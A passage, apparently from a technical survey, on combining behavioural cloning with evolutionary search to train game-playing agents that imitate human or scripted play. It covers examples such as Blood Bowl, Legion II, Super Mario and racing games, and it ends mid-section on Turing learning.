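The chess researchers took one candidate from each of ten runs rather than the ten best from a single run, because candidates from the same run tend to have very similar weights, and they warned of "inbreeding". Their algorithm recombined parents bit by bit at random, so if two parents differ in $d$ bits, a child differs from each of them in $d/2$ bits on average. When the parents are nearly identical, recombination hardly changes anything, and almost all the variation comes from mutation.

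Using several clones is riskier with neural networks than with the chess program, where a given bit always belongs to the same weight, such as the penalty for a doubled pawn. Two networks that play almost identically may use their internal units for different purposes, so a child that takes half its weights from each can play worse than both. A designer can avoid this by starting evolution from a single clone, as researchers did with a Super Mario Bros. network. The first generation then consists of copies of the clone with random noise added to their weights, as in evolution strategies, so its diversity depends entirely on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of that noise.

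The right value of $\sigma$ depends on the clone's weights. If their size is typically around 0.05, a $\sigma$ of 0.01 changes each weight by about a fifth of that, while a $\sigma$ of 0.05 adds noise as large as the weights themselves. Some weights also affect the output more than others. For small mutations, the change in an output $f$ has a standard deviation of about $\sigma \lVert \nabla_\theta f \rVert$, where the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to the weights.

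A practical test is to compare the altered copies with the clone on the recorded states before evolution begins. A copy that chooses a different action in 1 per cent of states will differ from the clone about five times in a game of 500 steps, and some of those differences may lead to states that the demonstrator never reached. If the copies almost never differ from the clone, selection has little variation in behaviour to act on.

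The chess researchers left the mutation rate at 0.005 when they switched to coevolution. Assuming that the rate applies to each bit, as is usual, mutation changed an average of 1.1 of a child's 224 bits, and changed none in about a third of children. But changing even one bit could alter a weight greatly. The program stored its weights in Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ by a single bit. In the standard version, changing one bit of a six-bit weight of 4 can turn it into 5 or 59, depending on the bit.

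*Elitism*, the practice of copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, protects a good clone from harmful mutations. During the copying phase, it guaranteed that the highest number of matched moves never fell, because every candidate faced the same positions each time. The guarantee was weaker during coevolution because each program played 36 games per generation, which gave its percentage score a standard error of up to 8 points. An advantage of 60 Elo adds only about 9 points to the expected score, so a lucky program could easily finish ahead of a better one. Elitism also protects copied behaviour only until another candidate scores higher.

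Choosing when to stop copying is harder. In the chess experiment, the average number of matches had levelled off at about 1,500 by the end of the 200 generations, so further copying offered little. Results from Kanervisto and colleagues suggest that the cloning loss is a less reliable guide in other games. Test games during cloning, like those Spick and colleagues ran, are a more direct way to decide when to stop. The objective can also change gradually, as it did for a bot that plays the board game Blood Bowl.

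### MimicBot and the cost of an abrupt switch

*MimicBot* (Pezzotti, 2021) used cloning followed by gradient-based reinforcement learning, the same order as AlphaGo. It won Bot Bowl III, a competition for programs that play Blood Bowl, a fantasy version of American football. A player can move up to 11 pieces in a turn, and a failed action can end the turn. There are around $10^{50}$ possible turns. Two bots that moved at random played 350,000 games without scoring a touchdown. If an evolutionary algorithm started with random policies and selected for touchdowns, every candidate would probably score zero.

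The demonstrator was a hand-written program with roughly the skill of a novice human. Pezzotti recorded 200 games of it playing against itself, which gave 400,000 state-action pairs, and trained a clone on 300,000 of them. The clone beat the random bot in all 300 test games. Against the demonstrator it won 61, drew 99 and lost 140.

Pezzotti then trained the clone further with a reinforcement learning algorithm called A2C, and its play collapsed until it could neither win nor score. A2C trains a policy together with a *critic*, which predicts the total future reward $V(s_t)$ from each state. If the reward that actually follows is $R_t$, the algorithm changes the policy's weights in the direction

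$$\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The algorithm makes an action more likely if it earns more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it earns less. Cloning had trained the policy but not the critic, so the critic's early predictions were meaningless. If the critic predicts a reward of 5 in a state where good play earns 1, the algorithm makes the good play less likely.

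To prevent the collapse, Pezzotti alternated between 40 reinforcement learning updates and 40 cloning updates on the original recordings. This kept the policy close to the demonstrator while the critic learned. After 12 million game steps, he stopped the cloning updates and let the policy change freely.

An evolutionary algorithm that selects on final scores has no critic, so it cannot fail in this way. A mutated clone that stops scoring gets a low fitness, and elitism keeps the best candidate unchanged. An abrupt switch is therefore less dangerous for playing strength in evolution than it was in Pezzotti's experiment. However, selecting on scores does not protect habits that do not affect the score.

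The later versions of the bot played the demonstrator 300 times each.

| Version | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 61 | 99 | 140 |
| After mixed training | 114 | 97 | 89 |
| After further training, mostly against itself | 126 | 97 | 77 |
| With advanced hand-written rules added | 188 | 77 | 35 |

The bot clearly improved on the clone, but there is only weak evidence that mixed training alone made it better than the demonstrator. It won 25 more games than it lost against the demonstrator, a smaller margin than the 43 games (112 wins to 69) that separated the demonstrator from an identical copy of itself over 300 games. After mixed training, the largest gain in wins against the demonstrator came from hand-written rules that handled obvious decisions, such as which die to choose, and blocked some risky moves.

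The optimised policy also did things that its demonstrator had not. The scripted bot never passed the ball, but the versions trained against themselves did, and they also learned to hold some pieces back to stop opponents from reaching the end zone. These changes are improvements if the goal is to win Bot Bowl, but would be distortions if it were to copy the scripted bot. Pezzotti acknowledges that it is unclear how far the final policy had moved from the original, which is also a gap in the chess work.

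### Recent agents pretrained on recorded play

Recent game agents use the same first step on a much larger scale. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in 3D games using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The researchers took a Gemini model already trained on text and images, trained it to reproduce recorded human play, and then improved it with reinforcement learning. This is the sequential hybrid with gradient-based optimisation in place of evolution.

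The researchers mixed Gemini's ordinary training data with the recordings during the cloning stage, which they found crucial for preserving the model's ability to talk and reason. In the reinforcement learning stage, each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked whether the agent had succeeded. People suggested many of the tasks after exploring the games, and the researchers removed those that a human could not finish within the time limit. In some tasks, the agent also earned rewards for following instructions and being easy to control.

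The finished agent completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to the human success rate. That rate may understate human ability, since people often ran out of time on tasks with limits as short as three seconds. The tests also measure only task completion, not how closely the agent resembles the people in the recordings. However, the SIMA team made some tests stricter by limiting how many actions the agent could take after finishing, so an agent that completes a task and then keeps pressing buttons can fail.

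In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used cloning alone to train a single policy on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that show an image of the player's controller on screen, and trained another network to read the button presses and joystick positions from that image. This network read the buttons correctly in 96 per cent of frames on average.

Magne and colleagues kept only segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, because a model trained on all the footage predicted "do nothing" too often. This filter discarded 45 per cent of the data and probably also changed what the policy learned about human play, since waiting is part of how people play some games. A clone can therefore differ from its demonstrators before any optimisation for score begins.

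To test this pretraining, the researchers left one game out of it, then trained the model on a limited number of recordings from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on those recordings. In a 3D role-playing game with 30 hours of recordings, the pretrained model's success rate was 52 per cent higher in relative terms for combat and 25 per cent higher for navigation, but only 5 per cent higher for tasks specific to that game. Both networks learned by gradient descent on demonstrations, and Magne and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

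NitroGen could in principle serve as the starting point for evolution, but the second phase would take far more computation than in chess. An evolutionary algorithm would have to run the game and a network of about 500 million weights for every candidate it tested, on tasks that last up to several minutes. It would also need an automatic fitness function for each task, because people judged whether each of NitroGen's attempts had succeeded.

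## Cloning inside the evolutionary loop

A sequential hybrid has no step that restores a copied habit after mutation or selection removes it. Other hybrids train the candidates on the recordings in every generation and still choose parents by score.

### Lamarckian and Baldwinian inheritance

An evolutionary algorithm stores each candidate as a *genome*, here a list of network weights $\theta$. Let $T(\theta)$ be the weights after brief training on the demonstrations. The trained network plays the game, so the candidate's fitness is $F(T(\theta))$.

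Under *Lamarckian inheritance*, as in NERO, the algorithm writes $T(\theta)$ back into the genome for the children to inherit. Under *Baldwinian inheritance*, it discards $T(\theta)$ after the test, so the children inherit the untrained $\theta$ and have to repeat the training.

Lamarckian selection acts on the policy itself, and short spells of training add up over the generations, whereas Baldwinian selection favours starting weights from which a little training leads to a high score. Bodnar, Day and Lió (2019), in *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe the Baldwin effect in biology as a process by which genes assimilate learned behaviour over many generations. In a game, this would happen when the demonstrations and the score favour the same behaviour, because a network that starts closer to that behaviour ends up closer to it after training.

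If the demonstrations and the score disagree, Baldwinian selection can cancel the imitation. Suppose the demonstrations favour a weight of 0, the score is highest at 1, and each round of training moves the weight 20 per cent of the way to 0. A genome that starts at 1.25 then reaches 1 after training and gets the highest fitness. The candidate trains on the demonstrations in every generation, but they have no effect on how it finally plays. Longer training requires a higher starting value, and if training always ends near 0 wherever it starts, no starting value can compensate.

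### Legion II with examples

Bryant and Miikkulainen used the Lamarckian version in Legion II, with five legions, three cities and 200 turns per game. The game score is the amount of pillage, so lower is better.

A single network controls all five legions, one after another. Its 39 inputs encode the approximate positions of cities, barbarians and other legions near the legion being moved. They feed ten hidden neurons and then seven output neurons, one for staying put and one for each neighbouring cell. The network has 477 weights, including one bias per neuron. Since the legions share these weights, whether each one guards a city or roams has to depend on its surroundings.

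The evolutionary algorithm kept a separate breeding population for each of the 17 neurons. It built each network by drawing one neuron at random from each population, then gave the network's score to all 17. A good neuron could land in a network with bad ones, so the algorithm tested each neuron in three networks per generation and gave it the average of their scores.

In *Evolving Visibly Intelligent Behavior for Embedded Game Agents*, the dissertation behind the study, Bryant (2006) says he recorded the demonstrations himself. He played 12 games under each of two doctrines. L0 keeps a guard inside its city, and L1 lets it step one cell out. Combined with the safety rule, L1 allows a guard to leave only when exactly one barbarian is next to the city, because a second could slip in.

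Each game produced 1,000 examples, one for each legion on each turn. Bryant reserved the twelfth game for testing, which left 11,000 training examples per doctrine. Before each evaluation, the algorithm trained the network for one pass through a random 5,000 of them, using backpropagation, which computes how each weight should change to reduce the error. It then wrote the new weights back into the 17 neurons. Over 5,000 generations with three evaluations each, a line of descent could accumulate 15,000 passes.

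Fitness was still the game score alone. The algorithm also used games, not examples, to decide which network to save at the end of a run.

| | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differ from the human's, evolution alone | 77.0% | 54.8% |
| Moves that differ, with enough examples | 14–19% | 20–27% |
| Average distance from a city to the nearest legion, evolution alone | just over 0.5 cells | just over 0.5 cells |
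| Average distance, with 5,000 examples per pass | 0 | about 0.2 cells |

The 2007 paper's figure of about half for evolution alone fits L1 but not L0. Picking one of the seven actions at random would give 86 per cent disagreement, so evolution alone was close to chance on the L0 test game. About 1 per cent of the recorded L0 moves were slips by the player that broke the doctrine, and these caused a small part of the disagreement that remained with examples.

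The change is clearer in how well the guards followed the doctrines' rules. With evolution alone, about half the cities had no legion inside at any given time, because the guards kept stepping in and out. With the L0 examples, guards never left their cities once they had reached them. With the L1 examples, guards still left, but mostly when the doctrine allowed it. After the opening turns, violations of the distance limit and of the safety rule each stayed at or below an average of 0.09 per turn across the three cities.

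Bryant also trained networks by backpropagation alone, with 20,000 passes through all 11,000 examples. From about turn 50 of a game, their adherence to the rules was generally indistinguishable from the hybrid's, so most of what the hybrid learned about the doctrines must have come from supervised training.

Evolution improved play at the start of the game, when legions stand at random positions and have to reach the cities. The hybrid gained its lead in most of the rule tests during this phase, and its game scores were also better and closer to the human's. A likely reason is that the first ten turns supply only 5 per cent of the examples, so they have little weight in the supervised loss, while an unguarded city loses points immediately.

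### How many examples it takes

Bryant varied the number of examples per pass from 5 to 5,000, with about eleven runs for each number. With up to 200 L0 examples, the networks played much as they would have with evolution alone. They disagreed with 65 to 80 per cent of the human's moves and had a median pillage score of around 4. With 500 or more, disagreement fell to between 14 and 19 per cent, but pillage rose to around 6. Closer imitation made the networks play worse because guards that never leave their cities are less effective than the ones evolution produces by itself.

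The L1 examples did not cause this conflict. L1 is a better strategy than the one evolution found alone, so the networks' scores improved slightly as they came to play more like the human.

Bryant and Miikkulainen knew that selection on the game score could "pull the population away from the target behavior" and suggested rewarding scores close to the human's instead of the best possible ones. Single runs show signs of this pull. In one L0 run, agreement with the human fell back considerably for long periods, even though each newly saved network had done better than the last on the validation games.

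### The balance between training and selection

A model with a single weight shows how the two influences settle. Let $c$ be the value that fits the demonstrations best and $e$ the value that gives the highest score. In each generation, supervised training closes a small fraction $k$ of the distance to $c$, and selection closes a small fraction $h$ of the distance to $e$. With Lamarckian inheritance, the weight stops moving when the two changes cancel:

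$$k(c-\theta) + h(e-\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta^* = \frac{kc + he}{k+h}.$$

If $k = 0.04$ and $h = 0.01$, the weight settles a fifth of the way from the demonstrator's value to the highest-scoring one. If selection is four times as strong, it settles halfway. If training stops, as in a sequential hybrid, $k$ is 0 and the weight goes all the way to $e$, however good the original clone was.

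More examples, more passes or a higher learning rate increase $k$. Stricter selection increases $h$, and so does greater variation among the candidates, because it gives selection more to choose from. The value of $h$ also depends on how much the behaviour affects the score. When the effect is very small, $h$ is close to 0 and even weak training determines the outcome. The guards' habit of stepping in and out is probably an example. It lost so little pillage that evolution never removed it, and for the same reason selection did little to counteract the examples when they removed it.

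The model predicts a gradual shift as the number of examples grows, but the L0 networks changed abruptly somewhere between 200 and 500 examples. This suggests that there were two distinct, fairly stable ways of playing, and that training had to be strong enough to move the population from one to the other. Bryant did not vary the strength of selection in these runs, so they test only the effect of training on the balance between the two.

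There may also be a limit to how much training is useful. Each neuron is used in several networks per generation, and backpropagation may change its weights differently in each. Bryant worried that too much of this would stop the 17 populations from adapting to one another, which was one reason for using only part of the examples in each pass.

### Human play as a mutation operator

Training can also replace random mutation. *Learning by Viewing* (Feldmeier and Fraser, 2023) does this in Neatest, a program that tests games written in Scratch, a programming language for children. Neatest evolves networks to play a game until they reach a particular statement in its code, such as one that runs only when the player wins. Fitness measures how close a network gets to that statement. A network succeeds only if it reaches the statement in ten randomised runs.

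One person who knew the games played eight of them and recorded a minute of each. To mutate a network's weights, the algorithm either changed them at random, as before, or trained the network by gradient descent on recordings that had reached the same statement. The hybrid is Lamarckian because children inherit the trained weights. The researchers tried four probabilities of using gradient descent and ran each version 30 times per game, for five hours each time.

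| Weight mutations that used gradient descent | Runs that reached a win, average over eight games | Runs that won FlappyParrot | Time to reach 97.36% code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 5 hours |
| 30% | 20.3 | 13 | 169 minutes |
| 60% | 20.6 | 7 | 72 minutes |
| 100% | 21.4 | 4 | 52 minutes |

Gradient descent saves time because it learns from the recordings without running the game. The largest gain was in SpaceOdyssey, where wins rose from 1 run in 30 to all 30. Coverage is less informative than wins, since even random inputs covered 91 per cent of the code on average.

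The failure in FlappyParrot comes from how Feldmeier and Fraser prepared the recordings. The player steers a parrot between pipes by pressing the space bar at the right moments. The researchers had left out the times when the player did nothing, so every remaining example was a press of the space bar, and the networks learned to press it continuously. In an earlier comparison with three-minute recordings, the networks won FlappyParrot in 6 runs when the data included even short waits and in only 1 when it included none. But including waits worsened the average result over all eight games, so the researchers removed them from every game's recordings.

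Feldmeier and Fraser also found that one minute of recorded play worked better than three, with an average of 21.4 wins compared with 18.1. Longer recordings made each mutation slower, and the researchers warn against fitting the recordings too closely, because human play only approximates what they wanted from the networks. They did not measure whether the networks played like the person, and had no reason to, since the recordings in Neatest were a shortcut to a high score. In Legion II, by contrast, the examples defined the behaviour that the researchers wanted. A designer who wants only a shortcut can drop the recordings as soon as they stop helping.

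### Evolving the examples instead of the weights

In *Evolutionary Selective Imitation*, Eliya and Herrmann (2020) use evolution to choose what a network imitates. Each genome is a small set of state-action pairs. To evaluate a set, the algorithm trains a network with random initial weights to imitate it, lets the network play, and uses the total reward as the set's fitness. It then discards the weights, so only the state-action pairs are passed on.

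The algorithm needs no demonstrator, because the first set of pairs comes from a run of random actions. To make a new candidate set, it keeps a random half of the current pairs and replaces the rest with pairs from the best run so far. At first it draws only on the opening few steps of that run, then extends this range one step at a time. Eliya and Herrmann found this restriction critical to success, presumably because a policy that falls over at the start gains nothing from examples of what to do later.

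On BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk to the end of a course, a network trained on only 25 evolved pairs averaged 300.02 points over 100 trials, just above the 300 needed to count as solving the task. A network trained on five pairs averaged 217. In Plunder, a game about shooting at enemy ships, the method scored 12.8 on levels it had not trained on, compared with 5.07 for a published baseline that used gradient-based reinforcement learning. However, the researchers tuned their settings for each game and could not repeat this success in some other games from the same collection, such as Starpilot and Bossfight.

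An advantage of the method is that a person can inspect the pairs before using the policy. Eliya and Herrmann say that the five pairs encompass the walker's entire strategy, but this seems too strong, because the network has 2,804 parameters and five examples leave open what it does in most states. Its behaviour in those states depends partly on its random initial weights. The algorithm keeps the best network it finds, so part of that network's score may come from lucky initial weights.

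Eliya and Herrmann suggest that the method could also start from a human demonstration and improve on it. Selection would then act on the recorded demonstration itself. Once a network's run beat the human's, each update would replace half of the pairs in the set with pairs from the better run. After five such updates, fewer than one of 25 human pairs would remain on average, unless the human pairs raised the score enough for selection to favour sets that kept them. The networks would still imitate their data just as closely, but very little of that data would come from the human.

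### Cloning as a form of crossover

Cloning can also recombine two networks whose internal units have different functions, because the child can learn from its parents' behaviour instead of receiving a mixture of their weights.

Gangwani and Peng (2017), in *Policy Optimization by Genetic Distillation*, first train a small network to choose which parent should act in each state, using the parents' high-reward runs. This selector and the two parents form a combined policy, which the child learns to copy. To limit compounding copying errors, Gangwani and Peng use DAgger, in which the combined policy labels the states that the child reaches. Because the demonstrators are programs, they can label as many states as necessary. The method replaces random mutation with gradient-based reinforcement learning, so it is only partly evolutionary.

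Bodnar and colleagues replace the selector with a critic $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The critic belongs to a separate agent that trains alongside the population by gradient-based reinforcement learning. Each candidate stores up to 8,000 recent steps of play. A child starts with one parent's weights, receives the latest half of its examples from each parent, and trains for 12 passes to minimise

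$$L(\theta_z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mu_z(s_i) - a^*(s_i) \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mu_z(s_i) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mu_z(s)$ is the child's action and $a^*(s)$ is the parent action that has the higher critic value in state $s$. The second term discourages extreme outputs. The actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, so the loss uses squared differences rather than probabilities.

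The algorithm also makes mutation gentler. It measures how strongly each weight affects the network's actions on stored states and divides that weight's random change by this amount, so sensitive weights change less. This would be useful for any population that starts from a clone.

Bodnar and colleagues report that their method outperformed the earlier hybrid it built on, and two leading methods of gradient-based reinforcement learning, in all five of their simulated locomotion tasks. Neither they nor Gangwani and Peng used human demonstrations. If the first parents were clones of a person, a child would keep any human habit that both parents shared, at least in the states it trained on. Where the parents differed, the critic would determine which parent's behaviour the child copied, so this kind of cloning also selects for reward.

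### Cloning what evolution has produced

A few systems reverse the order and clone the results of evolution. Muir and James (2022), in *Combining Evolutionary Search with Behaviour Cloning for Procedurally Generated Content*, used a genetic algorithm to turn random layouts into playable mazes and Super Mario Bros. levels. They recorded the changes leading from each random layout to a finished level as state-action pairs. Their policy finds the recorded layout most similar to the current one and applies the next several changes from that recording.

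Once trained, this policy produces new levels much faster than another run of evolution would. It worked poorly when the genetic algorithm had stopped at the first acceptable maze, and well when at least half of the final generation was acceptable. Its levels looked quite different from the evolved ones. Muir and James still used the fitness function to decide when a level was good enough.

*Autoverse* (Earle and Togelius, 2024) evolves the games themselves. Its algorithm changes the rules and maps of small grid games and favours those in which a search program takes longest to find its best solution. A network then learns to copy the search program's solutions. On evolved games outside its training set, this clone averaged a reward of 166 when it could see the current game's rules and 152 when it could not. Gradient-based reinforcement learning then trains the clone further. Evolution continues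 to supply new games during this stage, but now favours those in which the agent's predictions of its own reward are furthest off.

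## Using resemblance itself as the fitness

In the hybrids described so far, a policy learns from the demonstrations through supervised training, while selection rewards something else, usually the score. A designer can instead build the demonstrations into the fitness function, so that evolution keeps the candidates whose play most resembles the recording. In *Imitating human playing styles in Super Mario Bros*, Ortega, Shaker and colleagues (2012) call this *indirect imitation* and call behavioural cloning *direct imitation*.

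Let $\tau_\theta$ be the run that a policy with weights $\theta$ produces when it plays, $\tau^*$ the recorded run and $d$ a distance between runs. Indirect imitation looks for the weights that maximise

$$F(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(\tau_\theta, \tau^*)\big].$$

Because $F$ depends on the states the candidate itself reaches, indirect imitation can repair compounding error. Suppose two candidates each disagree with the demonstrator once, at step 100 of a 500-step game. One makes a needless hop on flat ground. The other misses a jump and spends the remaining 400 steps against a wall. Their cloning losses may be identical, but the second candidate's run is much further from the recording. If a mutation frees it from the wall, its fitness rises, even though the recording contains no example of how to get free.

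Unlike DAgger, indirect imitation needs only the recording. But each run yields a single number, which does not show which of the 500 actions was wrong, so the algorithm has to play a great many games. Evolution doesn't need gradients of $d$, so the designer can use any measure a program can compute.

### Imitating ten Super Mario players

Ortega and colleagues had ten people play the same 40 levels of Infinite Mario Bros, a free version of Super Mario Bros. Their network has 65 inputs, five hidden units and five outputs, one for each button. The inputs are two 4-by-7 grids around Mario, one for terrain and one for enemies, plus nine other values, such as the distance to the next gap and whether he can jump.

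For each player, the researchers first trained a clone by backpropagation. They duplicated the rarer actions in the data until every action appeared equally often. This may have handicapped the clone, since it made occasional actions such as ducking as common in the data as running to the right.

Evolution started from the clone's weights and ran for 2,000 generations with a population of ten. This is a sequential hybrid, like the chess work, but its second stage used resemblance as the fitness instead of task performance. It is unclear how much of the clone survived. Mutation added noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the weights it changed, which is enough to alter a network's behaviour drastically, and Ortega and colleagues report no comparison run from random weights.

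To calculate fitness, they compared Mario's position with the human's at the same frame. In an early version, a candidate that got stuck near the start accumulated error until the end of the recording, however well it might have played the rest of the level. The final version moves the candidate to the human's position whenever the two are more than 200 pixels apart. Over $L$ levels, the printed formula is

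$$f = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} (100R_i + D_i),$$

where $R_i$ is the number of resets on level $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 10, and $D_i$ is the average distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 50. A single point of $R_i$ outweighs the whole range of $D_i$, so the distance mainly separates candidates that need equally many resets.

As printed, $f$ is a cost, because straying more often makes it larger. But Ortega and colleagues treat higher values as better in their results and explain that few resets lead to a high fitness. They must have reversed the scale, although they print no formula for this. If they subtracted the cost from a constant, a gain of 160 points corresponds to a drop of roughly 1.6 on the ten-point reset scale, whatever the constant was.

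The researchers also optimised the same measure with *dynamic scripting*, a form of reinforcement learning that uses neither evolution nor gradients. It adjusts the weights of 315 readable rules, such as "if there is a gap in front and Mario can jump, jump high", and builds a policy from ten of them. For comparison, they tested two agents evolved only for success in the game, REALM and GEBT. Instead of a neural network, REALM uses a set of rules and GEBT uses a behaviour tree, whose branching nodes select among the actions at its tips.

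Finally, 67 spectators each watched six pairs of videos and picked the player in each pair that they thought was human. The last column of the table shows how often each player was picked, as a share of the pairs it appeared in.

| Player | Optimised for | Resemblance | Game score | Picked as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | – | 2,912.8 | 82% |
| Neuroevolution | resemblance | 678.5 | 829.3 | 66% |
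| Dynamic scripting | resemblance | 695.2 | 1,113.3 | 56% |
| REALM | game success | 471.4 | – | 47% |
| GEBT | game success | 521.8 | – | 33% |
| Clone | recorded actions | 518.6 | 352.0 | 16% |

The evolved policy scored higher on resemblance than the clone for all ten players. Dynamic scripting scored slightly higher still, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Spectators preferred the evolved policy to the clone in 20 of 21 pairs, but to a real human in only 9 of 29.

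According to their comments, spectators recognised the humans by their pauses after risky manoeuvres, hesitation at dangerous places and occasional wrong button presses. The clone made errors that a human would be very unlikely to make, such as running in place against a wall. One comment pointed out that a three-year-old might also walk into a wall, so this error is hard to interpret without knowing who the demonstrator was.

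The game scores show that the repair was incomplete. Finishing a level is worth 1,024 points. For four of the ten players, the evolved policy averaged fewer than 270 points per level, so it cannot have finished more than a quarter of the levels. The humans it imitated averaged between 2,500 and 3,500 points.

The resets are a likely reason. During evolution, a policy that cannot clear an obstacle is penalised and reset to the other side, where it can still achieve a good fitness. In ordinary play, it stays stuck at the obstacle. The resets therefore make the fitness measure fairer to a policy with one weakness, but they also reduce the selection pressure to remove that weakness.

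### High resemblance without good imitation

The evolved policy had its highest resemblance values, 864 and 886, for players 9 and 10, who had the lowest game scores. Ortega and colleagues suggest that this is because these players died early. A short recording gives the candidate little time to stray, so it needs few resets even if it imitates the player poorly.

GEBT shows how large this effect can be. It was not trained on the players' recordings, yet its resemblance to player 9 was 762, higher than the evolved imitators scored for seven of the ten players. The values are therefore only comparable between policies measured against the same player. Dividing the number of resets by the length of the recording would probably reduce the problem.

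Averaged over all ten players, GEBT's 521.8 was also close to the clone's 518.6, and GEBT was ahead for six of them. Ortega and colleagues write that every agent trained to imitate had a higher imitation score than those built to score well, but their results contradict this for the clone. This is probably because anyone who plays a level competently moves right at a similar pace and survives the same obstacles, so the imitation score partly measures competence.

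This could mean that evolution increased the resemblance only by making the policies play better, but the results for player 2 count against that. The policy evolved for this player scored 247 in the game, well below the clone's 451, but its resemblance rose from 421 to 624.

Spectators picked REALM over the clone in 24 of 31 pairs, although REALM scored lower on average on the resemblance measure. They were judging whether the play looked human, whereas the measure compares it with one person's route.

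A more direct test would check whether the policy evolved for one player resembles that player more than it resembles the others. Ortega and colleagues leave this for future work but show some example routes. On one level, player 6 died early and so did the policies evolved to imitate this player, while player 3 and the corresponding policies finished the level.

### Player models for racing games

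Several years earlier, Togelius, De Nardi and Lucas had used resemblance as the fitness in a racing game. *How better AI can make racing games more fun* (Togelius, 2007) argues that most racing games would gain little from faster opponents, because few people want to finish last every time. The researchers wanted a model of each player's driving so that a second evolutionary algorithm could design tracks that the player would enjoy.

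*Making Racing Fun Through Player Modeling and Track Evolution* (2006) presented a first version that matched only a player's average speed on three tracks, and concluded that accurate player modelling posed significant challenges. *Towards automatic personalised content creation for racing games* (2007) measured the driving in more detail.

The researchers tried direct imitation first. A neural network trained on the recordings rarely completed a lap. A second method, which found the most similar recorded situation and repeated the player's action, also rarely completed one, although it reproduced the player's style almost perfectly at the start. Small random disturbances then put the car in a situation unlike anything in the recording, and it crashed. No policy could recover from a crash, because no player had crashed during the recordings.

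For indirect imitation, Togelius and colleagues started from a policy they had evolved to drive robustly on many tracks, so the demonstrations affected the policy only through the fitness function. Each player drove a test track with 30 waypoints, and the researchers recorded the car's speed and sideways position at each one. They used these 60 numbers and the total distance covered to represent the player's style.

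The algorithm selected candidates in three steps. From a population of 100, it kept the 50 whose total progress was closest to the player's. Of those, it kept the 30 that best matched the player's speeds, and then the 20 that best matched the player's sideways positions. It made four mutated copies of each survivor to restore the population to 100.

This *cascading elitism* puts progress first because a candidate must pass that test to reach the others. But later steps can still undo the selection for progress. If the candidates with the most accurate speeds had the least accurate progress, the second step would keep the 30 with the worst progress of the 50 that passed the first. Togelius and colleagues acknowledge this problem and chose the group sizes by hand.

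The five modelled players covered between 1.31 and 2.59 laps in 1,500 time steps. After 50 generations, the evolved policies reproduced these differences. The model of Togelius himself drove fast on the straights, stayed close to the wall in the long curve and crashed into the wall at the first sharp turn. The model of the slowest player drove slowly and steadily along the middle of the track.

Selection for task fitness would probably have removed the crash and the slow driving. Resemblance fitness kept the crash, and for the cautious player it had to make a competent policy slower. However, the models' speeds and positions still differed from the players' at most waypoints. The researchers also compared them on the same track used for evolution, so the comparison does not show whether a model would drive like its player on other tracks.

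The racing policies started competent and acquired a style, while the Mario policies started as weak clones and never came close to the humans' scores. This suggests that a robust starting policy can supply skills that the recordings lack, but the games differ too much for a firm conclusion. Neither study compared the two starting points. Ortega and colleagues suggest a different remedy, selecting for both resemblance and performance, as van Hoorn and colleagues had done in a racing game.

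### Comparing sequences of button presses

The Mario and racing measures compare where the player goes. In *Learning from Play*, Gaudl, Osborn and Bryson (2015) instead compared which buttons the player presses. They evolved short Java programs to play a platform game similar to Mario, because a designer can read and edit a program more easily than a neural network.

Their fitness function uses an *edit distance*, the lowest total weight of the deletions, insertions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of events into another. If the human pressed right, right, jump, right and the program pressed right, jump, jump, right, one replacement makes the sequences match. The designer sets the weight of each kind of edit. Matched events must be within a set time of each other, so a jump at the start of a level cannot be matched with one at the end. The final distance ranges from 0 for identical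 sequences to 1 for sequences with nothing in common.

Edit distance between button presses penalises small timing differences only lightly, whatever their consequences. For example, a jump that comes a few frames late may drop Mario into a pit. Perhaps for this reason, Gaudl and colleagues combined the edit distance with the distance travelled through the level, which ranges from 0 to 256 units. They intended to give both equal emphasis.

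Good solutions, in which the program finished the level, appeared after an average of 700 generations. The results are preliminary and report only the combined fitness, with no separate figure for how closely the programs resembled the human players. A rise in fitness could therefore come largely from better progress through the level.

### A distance that prefers the wrong policy

A hand-written distance measure may give its best possible score to a bad imitation. *Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) proved this for a common measure, using a swarm of simulated robots that gather into a cluster. Each robot has a sensor that detects whether another robot is straight ahead. The robot runs its left wheel at a speed of −0.7 when the sensor detects nothing and at 1.0 when it detects a robot. In the simulations, the sensor detected nothing 91.2 per cent of the time.

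Suppose an observer records the robots' movements without knowing what their sensors detect, then compares a copy's wheel speed $X$ with a genuine robot's wheel speed $Y$ at the same moment. The copy is somewhere else in the swarm, so what it sees is independent of what the genuine robot sees. For a perfect copy, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 2 \times 0.912 \times 0.088 \times 1.7^2 \approx 0.46.$$

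A copy that ignores its sensor and always runs the wheel at the average speed of −0.55 has an expected error of $\mathrm{Var}(Y) \approx 0.23$. By this measure, it is twice as good as the perfect copy, even though no genuine robot uses that speed. When Li and colleagues evolved copies to minimise squared errors in speed and rotation, both settings for the left wheel ended up at about −0.54.

In a game, a frame-by-frame distance can have the same flaw wherever a demonstrator's choices vary at random. If a player passes some obstacles on the left and others on the right, the policy closest to that player on average is one that aims for the middle. The Mario measure is less vulnerable because the human and the candidate meet the same obstacles in the same order, but people still pause at different times.

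### Evolving the judge

Li and colleagues avoid this by evolving the measure too. *Turing Learning* has one population of models, which imitate the robots, and another of classifiers, which watch a movement and decide whether it is genuine. The fitness of model $j$ is the share of the $N$ classifiers that it fools:

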